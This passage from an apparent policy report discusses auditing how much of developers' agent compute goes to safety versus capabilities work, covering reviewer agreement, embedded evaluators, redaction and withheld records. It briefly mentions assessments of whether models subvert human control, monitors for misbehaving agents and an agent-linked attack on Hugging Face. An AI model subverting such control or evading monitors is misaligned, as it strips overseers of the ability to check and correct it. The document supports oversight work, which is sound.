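In this example, the project's description resolves two-thirds of the doubtful cases and takes a few minutes to read, while a long transcript might take an hour. With 400 tasks, the auditor could spend five minutes on each instruction and project description, then read the full transcripts of the 80 unclear tasks and of 40 others chosen at random. That would take about 153 hours, compared with 400 hours or more for reading every transcript. The 40 random transcripts matter because a misleading project name makes a wrong label look clear.

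### How far reviewers agree

No published study appears to measure how often people or AI models agree when they sort AI research into safety and capabilities. The closest evidence comes from studies where AI models judge other qualities of research.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six AI models seven recent papers on language processing and had the models propose small follow-up experiments. Each proposal included a fixed plan with a hypothesis and a threshold for the result. Two of the six models carried out the experiments in new sessions, and three AI auditors judged 412 of them. The auditors decided whether each experiment followed its plan and whether its evidence was valid, and rated its research value from 0 to 3. They saw the plan, the notes of the model that did the work, the output and the files, but not the paper that had inspired the experiment. They were therefore a little like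 an auditor who has a task's outputs but doesn't know the project.

Kanke measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score, such as Cohen's kappa, is 1 when the reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters a great deal when a category is rare. If two reviewers each picked 6 of 100 tasks at random to label as safety work, they would still agree on about 89 tasks, because both would label most tasks as capabilities work.

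The last column of this table applies Kanke's values to those two reviewers. It assumes that they labelled purpose as consistently as the AI judges assessed other qualities, which nobody has tested.

| What the AI judges assessed | Kappa between pairs of judges | Safety tasks the two reviewers would share, out of six each |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the plan | 0.09 to 0.32 | 1 or 2 |
| Validity of the evidence | 0.44 to 0.66 | 3 or 4 |
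| Research value, 0 to 3 | 0.56 to 0.69 | About 4 |
| Novelty (two other judges) | 0.27 | About 2 |

At a kappa of 0.32, the two reviewers would agree on about 92% of tasks. A developer could truthfully report 92% agreement even though most of the tasks that one reviewer labeled safety work were labeled capabilities work by the other.

Faithfulness may be the most relevant of these judgements, because an auditor who compares a task's declared aim with what the agent did is asking a similar question. The low kappa values need careful interpretation, because a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply when one category is rare. Unfaithful experiments were rare here, since a majority of the auditors found about 90% of the experiments both faithful and valid. Safety tasks are likely to be rare too, so kappa would be similarly hard to interpret in an audit of purpose.

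The novelty judgements show how much an estimated share can depend on the judge. Two models searched the literature and judged whether anyone had already done each of the 415 proposed experiments or something very close. One found close earlier work for 28 (7%) and the other for 117 (28%). If two models differed that much in classifying safety work, a developer could quadruple its reported safety share by switching from one to the other.

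Kanke also had three AI reviewers sort the experiments by their relation to the original paper, and for this task the reviewers could read the paper. They chose among answers such as that an experiment checked one of the paper's claims, built on the paper or opened a new direction. This is the closest Kanke comes to a question about purpose. At least two of the three reviewers gave the same answer for all but 9 of the 412 experiments. But about two-thirds of the experiments built on the paper, so three reviewers answering at random in the same overall proportions would have produced a majority roughly nine times in ten.

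To test the auditors' accuracy, Kanke had a model insert one defect into a copy of each of ten experiments. A majority of the auditors flagged eight of the copies and none of the originals. With only ten cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. That range is too wide for the correction for known error rates to be of much use. Technical defects may also be easier to find than a wrong purpose, since an auditor can spot many of them in the code.

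All of these labels come from AI models, and Kanke acknowledges that the study has no human baseline. People who know a company well might do better, or they might do worse if they have stronger opinions about which kinds of research deserve to be called safety. Kanke cites one earlier study which found that AI judges reproduced experts' preferences among research ideas little better than chance, and another which found that models leaned strongly towards approval when asked whether research proposals were sound. A model with that tendency might accept any safety label that the instruction offered.

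Agreement between similar models is also weaker evidence than agreement between different ones. When Kanke's models ranked experiments by how worthwhile they were, models from the same company agreed more with each other than with other companies' models. Anthropic used its own models to rate tasks for automation. If a developer labelled purpose the same way, its models might agree because they share a mistake. The auditor could use a model from another company, or have people check part of the sample.

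She could also measure reviewer agreement herself before relying on any labels. A random sample of 300 tasks would contain only about 18 safety tasks if the true share were 6%, so she would include extra tasks from safety projects. Two reviewers would label each record without seeing the developer's label or each other's. She could swap the project names on some records to test whether the reviewers were judging the work or just the name. She could then publish the kappa along with the number of records that both reviewers labeled as safety.

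Two details of Kanke's method would be worth copying. A reviewer who claimed that a paper already reported an experiment had to quote the passage, and the claim counted only if the passage was in the paper. A reviewer of task records could likewise be required to quote the line that supports her label. Kanke's agents also had to state in advance what larger study each experiment would justify. If researchers wrote a similar sentence about the intended use whenever they launched an agent, the auditor would have an explanation written before she chose which tasks to audit. It could still be false, but nobody could have tailored it to the sample.

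### Reporting doubt as a range

In the invented sample, the reviewer who has read the full transcripts finds that 6% of tasks are clearly safety work, 15% are mixed or unclear, and 79% are clearly capabilities work. She should report that safety's share is between 6%, if none of the mixed or unclear tasks count as safety work, and 21%, if all of them do. Splitting those tasks evenly would give 13.5%, but reporting that single figure would overstate how precisely she knows the share.

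The range shows which decisions depend on how the doubtful tasks are classified. If a rule required 10% of tasks to be safety work, the developer would comply only if a little over a quarter of the doubtful tasks counted as safety work. If the rule required 30%, the developer would fail even if all of them did.

Sampling error widens this range. With 400 tasks, the margin is about 2.3 points around the 6% and 4 points around the 21%, so the full range is roughly 3.7% to 25%. The developer therefore could not be sure of meeting even a 5% minimum, although its lowest estimate is 6%. A larger sample would remove most of the sampling error but not the 15-point gap between 6% and 21%.

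Reporting mixed and unclear tasks separately helps show why a range is wide. Suppose that 9 of the 15 points come from tasks that serve both aims and 6 come from tasks whose records are too thin to judge. Better records could remove the 6 points from the range, but the other 9 would remain without a rule for counting mixed tasks. A developer should keep better records if thin ones caused the wide range, but may have done nothing wrong if the cause was mixed work.

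The auditor should also calculate the range weighted by compute. If the doubtful 15% of tasks included a few large training runs and used 40% of the compute, the compute-weighted range would be 40 percentage points wide.

### When safety work also makes models more capable

Even if every task record in a sample were correctly labelled with its intended purpose, the sample would not show how much the safety work advanced capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this kind of overlap in benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. It combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into a single score, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed that score. Many followed it closely, including a popular test of truthfulness, so a developer could point to better safety results when it had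 only trained a more capable model. Other safety tests did not follow capability, and on a test of dangerous knowledge the more capable models did worse because they knew more.

In 2025, some of the same researchers published MASK, a test meant to separate honesty from knowledge. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest. Tests like this make it easier to tell whether a safety project achieved its aim, but they don't measure how much the project helped capabilities. Chan and colleagues complain that the existing data on automated research come mainly from capability benchmarks, which may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

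Gan uses an economic model to ask how much a regulator would gain from knowing whether safety work also advances capabilities. In his baseline, a developer spends 50% of its compute on capabilities research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. Following a worked example by the AI Futures Project, he assumes that it takes 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, and that the probability of catastrophe is 75% if nobody intervenes.

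The regulator can order the developer to move compute to safety research, within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no advance in capabilities may come more than a year late. The regulator must set the shares of compute before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is less productive than expected, or its findings apply poorly to stronger models. In three, safety research has a spillover, so each unit of compute spent on it also advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit spent on capabilities research.

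Gan judges each choice of shares by its regret, the difference between the probability of catastrophe under those shares and the lowest probability the regulator could have achieved if it had known the truth in advance. The regulator picks the shares with the smallest worst-case regret. In the main version, these are 50% for capabilities research, 14.5% for safety research and 35.5% for customers. In all ten possibilities without a spillover, these shares are as good as an informed choice. Their largest regret is 5.9 percentage points, in a possibility with a spillover where the probability of catastrophe is 36.2% but would have been 30.3% with the best shares.

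The regulator's mistake in this case is to require too little safety research. If safety research also advances capabilities, better models arrive sooner and customers lose less. The regulator could then move more compute from customers to safety and stay within the limit on lost services. But it has to choose shares that respect the limit in all 13 possibilities, including those without a spillover, so it leaves that compute with customers. Knowing in advance whether there is a spillover would reduce the worst-case regret from 5.9 points to zero, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

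In this scenario, Gan assumed the size of the spillover and based the danger at each level of capability on the AI Futures Project's judgements. The main version also assumes that customers can use all the compute freed when capabilities research ends. If they can't use any of it, the worst-case regret under the best fixed shares is 4.9 points. The 5.9 points don't measure how much an audit would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

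The model also gives the regulator better information than any auditor would have. The regulator can learn for free, and with certainty, whether safety research as a whole has a spillover. An auditor would have to estimate this from a sample of tasks, months after the work, using labels that reviewers might dispute. Gan doesn't consider the value of such imperfect information, which is presumably less than 5.9 points.

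Gan's result still gives auditors a reason to record both what the researcher intended with each safety task and whether anyone later used the result to make a frontier model more capable. If auditors recorded only intent, a developer whose safety tasks were all sincere could get a perfect score even though a fifth of the benefit went to capabilities. Gan says that auditing a rule like his would mean checking how a developer divides its compute and whether its safety work also advances capabilities. He notes that the accord six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for independent auditors but sets no amount of compute for safety research.

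## What auditors may see and publish, and how trade secrets are protected

An auditor usually has to read about the project behind a task to find out what the task was for, and that project may be what the developer most wants to keep secret from its rivals. Suppose a developer's next flagship model keeps becoming unstable in training, and a researcher assigns an agent to find out why. The agent tries eight fixes, each in a test run of 20,000 GPU-hours, and only the last one works. A rival that obtained the task record could copy that fix and skip the seven failed runs, saving 140,000 GPU-hours.

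| What the record contains | What a rival could learn | Whether an auditor needs it to label the task |
|---|---|---|
| The fix that worked | A method to copy | In outline |
| The seven failures | Experiments to skip | Rarely |
| The model's size, structure and training data | How to design a similar model | Rarely |
| The project description and deadline | What the company will release, and when | Often |
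| The names of the staff involved | Whom to recruit | To arrange interviews, but not to publish |

The auditor can label this task without knowing how many layers the model has. She might not be able to label it without the project description, because a team that trains small models for safety experiments also needs stable training runs. Developers and evaluators have already argued over material that is both confidential and needed for evaluation. A person who knew of the AI companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters in October 2026 that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. This can lead to disputes and redactions, which remove confidential material from a record or report before others see it.

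Task records can contain secrets that aren't commercial, such as passwords, customers' data or descriptions of how the company's monitor catches misbehaving agents. A leak of any of these could help someone do harm.

No developer has published terms for an audit of task records. But in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began making arrangements with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, data and staff. These agreements show how much access developers will currently give.

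### Anthropic and Faculty

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September 2026 to bring in embedded evaluators. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, to lead the first such partnership. Faculty will evaluate models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's description of the work doesn't mention how its agents' effort is split between safety and capabilities.

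In the Accenture announcement, Anthropic promised evaluators "access comparable to an employee's", which would let them watch models in training, follow decisions about those models and talk to staff. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that evaluators would monitor its metrics and compared their access to that of its own risk assessment teams.

An employee's access and a risk team's access could differ a good deal in practice. An employee's access depends on the job, and an engineer who works on a product may be unable to open the pre-training team's records or see the company's computing budget. A risk team presumably has to look across the whole company, but it collects evidence of danger and may never have needed a list of ordinary tasks. The risk team's access seems more useful for drawing a sample, provided that it includes the full list of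 tasks and the compute logs. An auditor trying to understand the sampled tasks would be better off with an employee's access, since an employee can search old messages or ask a colleague why she launched an agent.

Neither promise settles what an evaluator may copy, keep or publish. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should have or how they should report their findings.

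The main objection to Faculty is that its parent company, Accenture, has other business with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter says that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess, or accept any payment that depends on their findings.

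That objection would be especially strong in an audit of purpose, because so many of the labels are matters of judgement. In the invented sample where 6% of tasks were clearly safety work and 15% were doubtful, an auditor who counted half of the doubtful tasks as safety work would report a safety share of 13.5%. She could defend each of those decisions, so nobody could easily show that a business relationship had influenced her.

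Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and it is discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the Accenture partnership isn't exclusive. Using only nonprofits would limit capacity, since METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Nonprofits also face questions about their independence. AFP reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, object to METR's links with people who invest in Anthropic or work there. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. If two evaluators labelled the same records without seeing each other's answers, a consistently lenient one would stand out, whoever funded it.

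### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge in September and promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, and model versions saved partway through training.

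The table compares the four assignments with what an audit of task records would need. METR will examine reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

| Assessor | What it will study | The nearest it comes to records of agents' research |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Evidence about models' behaviour during internal use |
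| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records of a model's attempts at training and test exercises |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transcripts from earlier training and test runs |
| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | None that OpenAI has announced |

None of these assignments covers the split between safety and capabilities work. Apollo comes closest to using the right records. One of the four questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether models subvert control during internal deployment. To answer it, the team may have to read about tasks that OpenAI's staff gave to agents, but it would be looking for misbehaviour. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo access to its monitoring systems and to behaviour they have flagged, which would be a very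 poor sample for estimating what agents usually work on. The exercises that METR will see have a different drawback, because they are part of a model's training rather than research the company wanted done.

Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access is limited to models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to.

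Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo also can't publish what those employees tell it unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule protects OpenAI if an employee misspeaks or misremembers, but it could complicate an audit of what agents' tasks were for. Suppose a researcher explains that her agent was speeding up a data loader for a study of lying models, and no document mentions the study. The auditor couldn't publish that explanation without an attestation. It is less clear whether the auditor could count the task as safety work in a published total, and an agreement for a task audit would have to settle that.

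Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce will see selected alignment tests, a large number of transcripts and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more access, and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. The two organisations plan a longer assessment after the pilot, in early 2027.

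Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can see it in advance and request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive a complete, unredacted version. Disputes can also go to that committee.

A ban on publishing results about internal models would seriously obstruct a task audit, because a developer may use its newest model for research before releasing it to customers, or without ever releasing it. An auditor under such a ban could publish results only for agents that run on released models. If those agents did a third of the work, the published results would leave out the other two-thirds. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

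Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company sets different terms for each assessor. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

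The lack of Slack access would matter more for labelling tasks than for testing a model. Anthropic used Slack messages in its own measurements, so an outside auditor without them would be checking a company's labels with less evidence than the company had.

Time would be less of a problem. In the hypothetical plan, the auditor reads 400 instructions and project descriptions, then 120 full transcripts, which takes about 153 hours. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, which comes to 144 hours together if they worked eight hours a day. A task audit would also need time for interviews and checking the list, but it could probably fit into a six-week visit.

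### Who controls the report

Before the November agreements, evaluators and developers disagreed about who would decide what the public could read. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said the companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

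Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

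The replies don't fully contradict the report. Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators is a form of editorial control, and it could apply to Faculty if Anthropic treats Faculty as new. OpenAI's account is consistent with the terms it later gave Apollo and Transluce, but a company can greatly limit what is published through redactions alone. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Almost everything in a task record is confidential, so under a broad reading of such a clause, the developer could block an evaluator from publishing even a percentage.

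Evaluators may soften a report even when nobody orders them to. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The evaluators stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their drafting and editing reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

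An audit of task records would leave less room for that kind of pressure, at least in its main result, the number of safety tasks. That number follows from the labels, and an auditor who has published her labelling rubric in advance can't soften it through wording. The pressure would instead fall on how she labels doubtful tasks and how prominently the report mentions them. She could resist some of it by fixing the format of the results before she sees any records.

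Developers also want time to respond before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix the problems assessors find. A delay makes sense for a security weakness, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. A company cannot change the share of last quarter's tasks that went to safety, so a few weeks to check for factual errors and trade secrets should be enough.

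*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would begin with the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security controls, and model alignment. The paper doesn't specify how to divide effort among these priorities. But an evaluator already checking how a developer monitors its agents would need many of the records used in a task audit, so sampling tasks each quarter might add relatively little intrusion.

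### Staff who talk to evaluators

An auditor who can't tell a task's purpose from its record has to ask the person who launched it, and that person has to feel free to answer. CNBC (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees. A company spokesperson said they had violated its policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones.

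OpenAI disputed that characterisation. It said that it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a message to an evaluator might break a company's rules on sensitive information and also be useful to the evaluation. The public evidence doesn't show what the employees shared. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with the outside report on the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI announced its November agreements, all three criticised the terms, saying they made it easy for the company to hide things.

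Even if OpenAI had good reason for the dismissals, they could discourage staff from talking to auditors, because employees can't see the evidence either. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo at least makes the rules clearer. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee who follows this procedure knows she isn't breaking a rule, but OpenAI learns that she wanted to talk.

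Random sampling in a task audit could give staff some protection. An auditor could interview everyone who launched a sampled task, so being interviewed would not suggest that a person was disloyal or under suspicion. The developer would approve the interviews once, for the whole sample, instead of choosing who is interviewed. Staff who wanted to report something outside the sample would still need another way to do so.

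### Ways to protect secrets during a review

The auditor could read the records at the developer's offices, on the developer's machines, and take away only her labels. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments provide for a secure on-site environment. But an auditor can still remember what she reads, and it is easy to remember that seven fixes failed. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed having company staff observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's protocols also cover cooling-off periods. An observer would protect secrets but weaken the audit somewhat, since employees may be less candid with a colleague in the room and the developer would learn which records had seemed suspicious.

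Reading records on the developer's machines also doesn't guarantee that the records are complete. METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts about the Hugging Face attack only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. A random sample from the first set would have looked sound but missed whatever was in the gaps.

Alternatively, the developer could give the auditor descriptions of the sampled tasks with the sensitive parts removed. "Make [redacted] faster for [redacted]" would be useless to her, but "make the code that feeds data to the processors faster, for a study of whether small models lie" gives the purpose without revealing a technical secret. The developer would be writing the evidence used to judge it, however, and could invent the study or exaggerate its importance, so the auditor would need to compare some of the descriptions with the originals. Descriptions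 that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when read together. If 50 of 400 tasks concerned models' long-term memory, a rival would have a good idea of the company's research priorities.

Under a third method, the developer's staff or models would label every task according to the auditor's rubric, and the auditor would recheck a random selection. This exposes far fewer records. The developer has to commit to its labels before it learns which ones the auditor will check, and she has to choose carefully which group of tasks to sample from. Suppose a developer labels 120 of 2,000 tasks as safety work, but 40 of those are really capabilities work. If the auditor rechecks 30 tasks chosen at random from all 2,000, she has about a 54% chance of finding none of the 40. If she draws her 30 from the tasks labelled as safety work, she can expect to find ten. She should also read some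 of the other 1,880, in case the developer mistakenly left safety work out of the 120.

The auditor could still miss a few wrong labels, so for a share weighted by compute, she should recheck all of the largest tasks and sample the rest.

A developer could also have a model read the records and give the auditor only summaries. Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. To protect individual users, Clio leaves out groups that are too small, and a further automated check looks for private information in the summaries. Analysts can browse the groups and see how common each one is.

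A version of Clio for task records could show an auditor that 4,000 tasks repaired data pipelines and 900 tested monitors for misbehaving agents. Its privacy rules would need to change, though. Clio drops groups below a minimum size to protect individual customers, but a developer's most important project may consist of two or three tasks. If those tasks used 40% of the compute and the system dropped them, the auditor would miss the largest part of what she came to measure. If it kept them, the group's title alone might reveal the company's plans. Groups based on subject, like Anthropic's 542 headings, would also mix repairs for safety experiments with repairs for the flagship model.

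Some evidence suggests that models summarise agents' records poorly. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' outputs often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. That was a hard case, with many agents working together, and sorting ordinary tasks may be easier. But a developer that chose the model and wrote its instructions could also slant the summaries, so the auditor would want to write the instructions herself and check the summaries against a random selection of full records.

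Publishing only totals protects individual records best. A figure such as "6% of research compute went to safety" reveals no methods or names, but a series of totals can still reveal details about individual projects. If a developer published weekly compute for each kind of research and only one large project ended in a given week, the drop would roughly equal that project's compute. Quarterly averages would make this harder to work out.

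Totals provide almost no protection against a dishonest developer. The developer could count a whole capabilities project as safety, leave out a platform or change its definition, and the published total would look the same as an honest one. Totals are a reasonable way to report to the public, but only after someone has checked the records.

### Forty withheld records

The developer may insist on withholding some records entirely, whatever method the auditor uses to read the rest. Suppose the auditor draws 400 records at random and the developer withholds 40 as too sensitive. She reads the other 360 and finds that 27 of them record safety work.

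Of the 360 tasks the auditor could read, 27 (7.5%) were safety work, but the share in the full sample of 400 also depends on the 40 withheld tasks. If none of those is safety work, the share is 27 / 400 = 6.75%. If all of them are, it is (27 + 40) / 400 = 16.75%. For all the tasks on the developer's list, sampling error widens this range to roughly 4.3% to 20.4%.

The 7.5% is probably a poor estimate, because the withheld tasks are unlikely to resemble the others. A developer has most reason to protect its work on the next flagship model. Suppose the law required a safety share of at least 7%, and all the withheld tasks were capabilities work. The developer would pass if the auditor ignored those tasks, even though it would fail if she counted them. Ignoring them would also let the developer improve its result by calling more of its capabilities work secret.

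The auditor could learn a lot by reading a few of the 40 records the developer chose to withhold, under stricter conditions, perhaps with no notes and a longer ban on working for a rival. Suppose she or a second reader opens ten of them, picked at random rather than by the developer, and finds one safety task. She can then be 95% confident that between 1 and 16 of the 40 are safety work, which puts the share in the whole sample between 7% and 10.75%. Reading these ten extra records narrows the range by almost two-thirds.

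The problem is usually worse for a compute-weighted share, since the most secret tasks may also be the largest. An auditor should therefore ask how much compute each withheld task used, even if the developer discloses nothing else about it.

### Terms a task audit would need

The following terms are inferred from these cases and from sampling statistics. No developer or evaluator appears to have proposed them as a set.

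1. The agreement would cover every agent task in a fixed period, including tasks by models that the developer uses only internally. A list of agreed models would let the developer move work to a model outside the list. The auditor would also need to check the list of tasks for completeness.

2. She would draw the sample herself and read the records in full on site, together with the project descriptions and the chain of instructions behind each task. If she couldn't read internal messages in general, she would at least need those about the sampled tasks.

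3. She could interview anyone who launched a sampled task, without separate approval for each person. The developer would promise not to punish staff for what they said about those tasks. Their explanations could influence her labels without an attestation, provided that she published only the totals and reported how many labels depended on an interview alone.

4. The developer could withhold a record only for reasons that both sides had written down before the draw. It would disclose the compute the task used, and someone outside the company would read a random selection of the withheld records.

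5. The auditor would have an unconditional right to publish the estimated shares, the ranges, the rubric and the number of records withheld. The developer could request redactions in her descriptions of individual tasks within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, but it would have no right to approve the report. A board committee or regulator would receive the unredacted version.

6. She would have no other significant business with the developer, and her pay would not depend on the result. She would also accept a limit on working for its rivals afterwards, as the price of reading the records in full.

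The first and fifth terms would probably be hardest to obtain, because OpenAI has kept results about internal models out of Transluce's public report and Anthropic wants to approve reports by new evaluators. The third goes well beyond what Apollo received. The others are closer to existing practice, since evaluators already work on site and Transluce has secured the right to report which of its requests OpenAI refused.

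A small evaluator that depends on a developer's invitation has little power to negotiate such terms, but a government could impose them on every developer at once. CNBC reports that California has enacted two laws on independent verification organisations, which would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and that a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also provides for them. A licence for such an organisation could specify which records it may read and which results it may always publish, so it would not have to negotiate these rights with the companies it audits.
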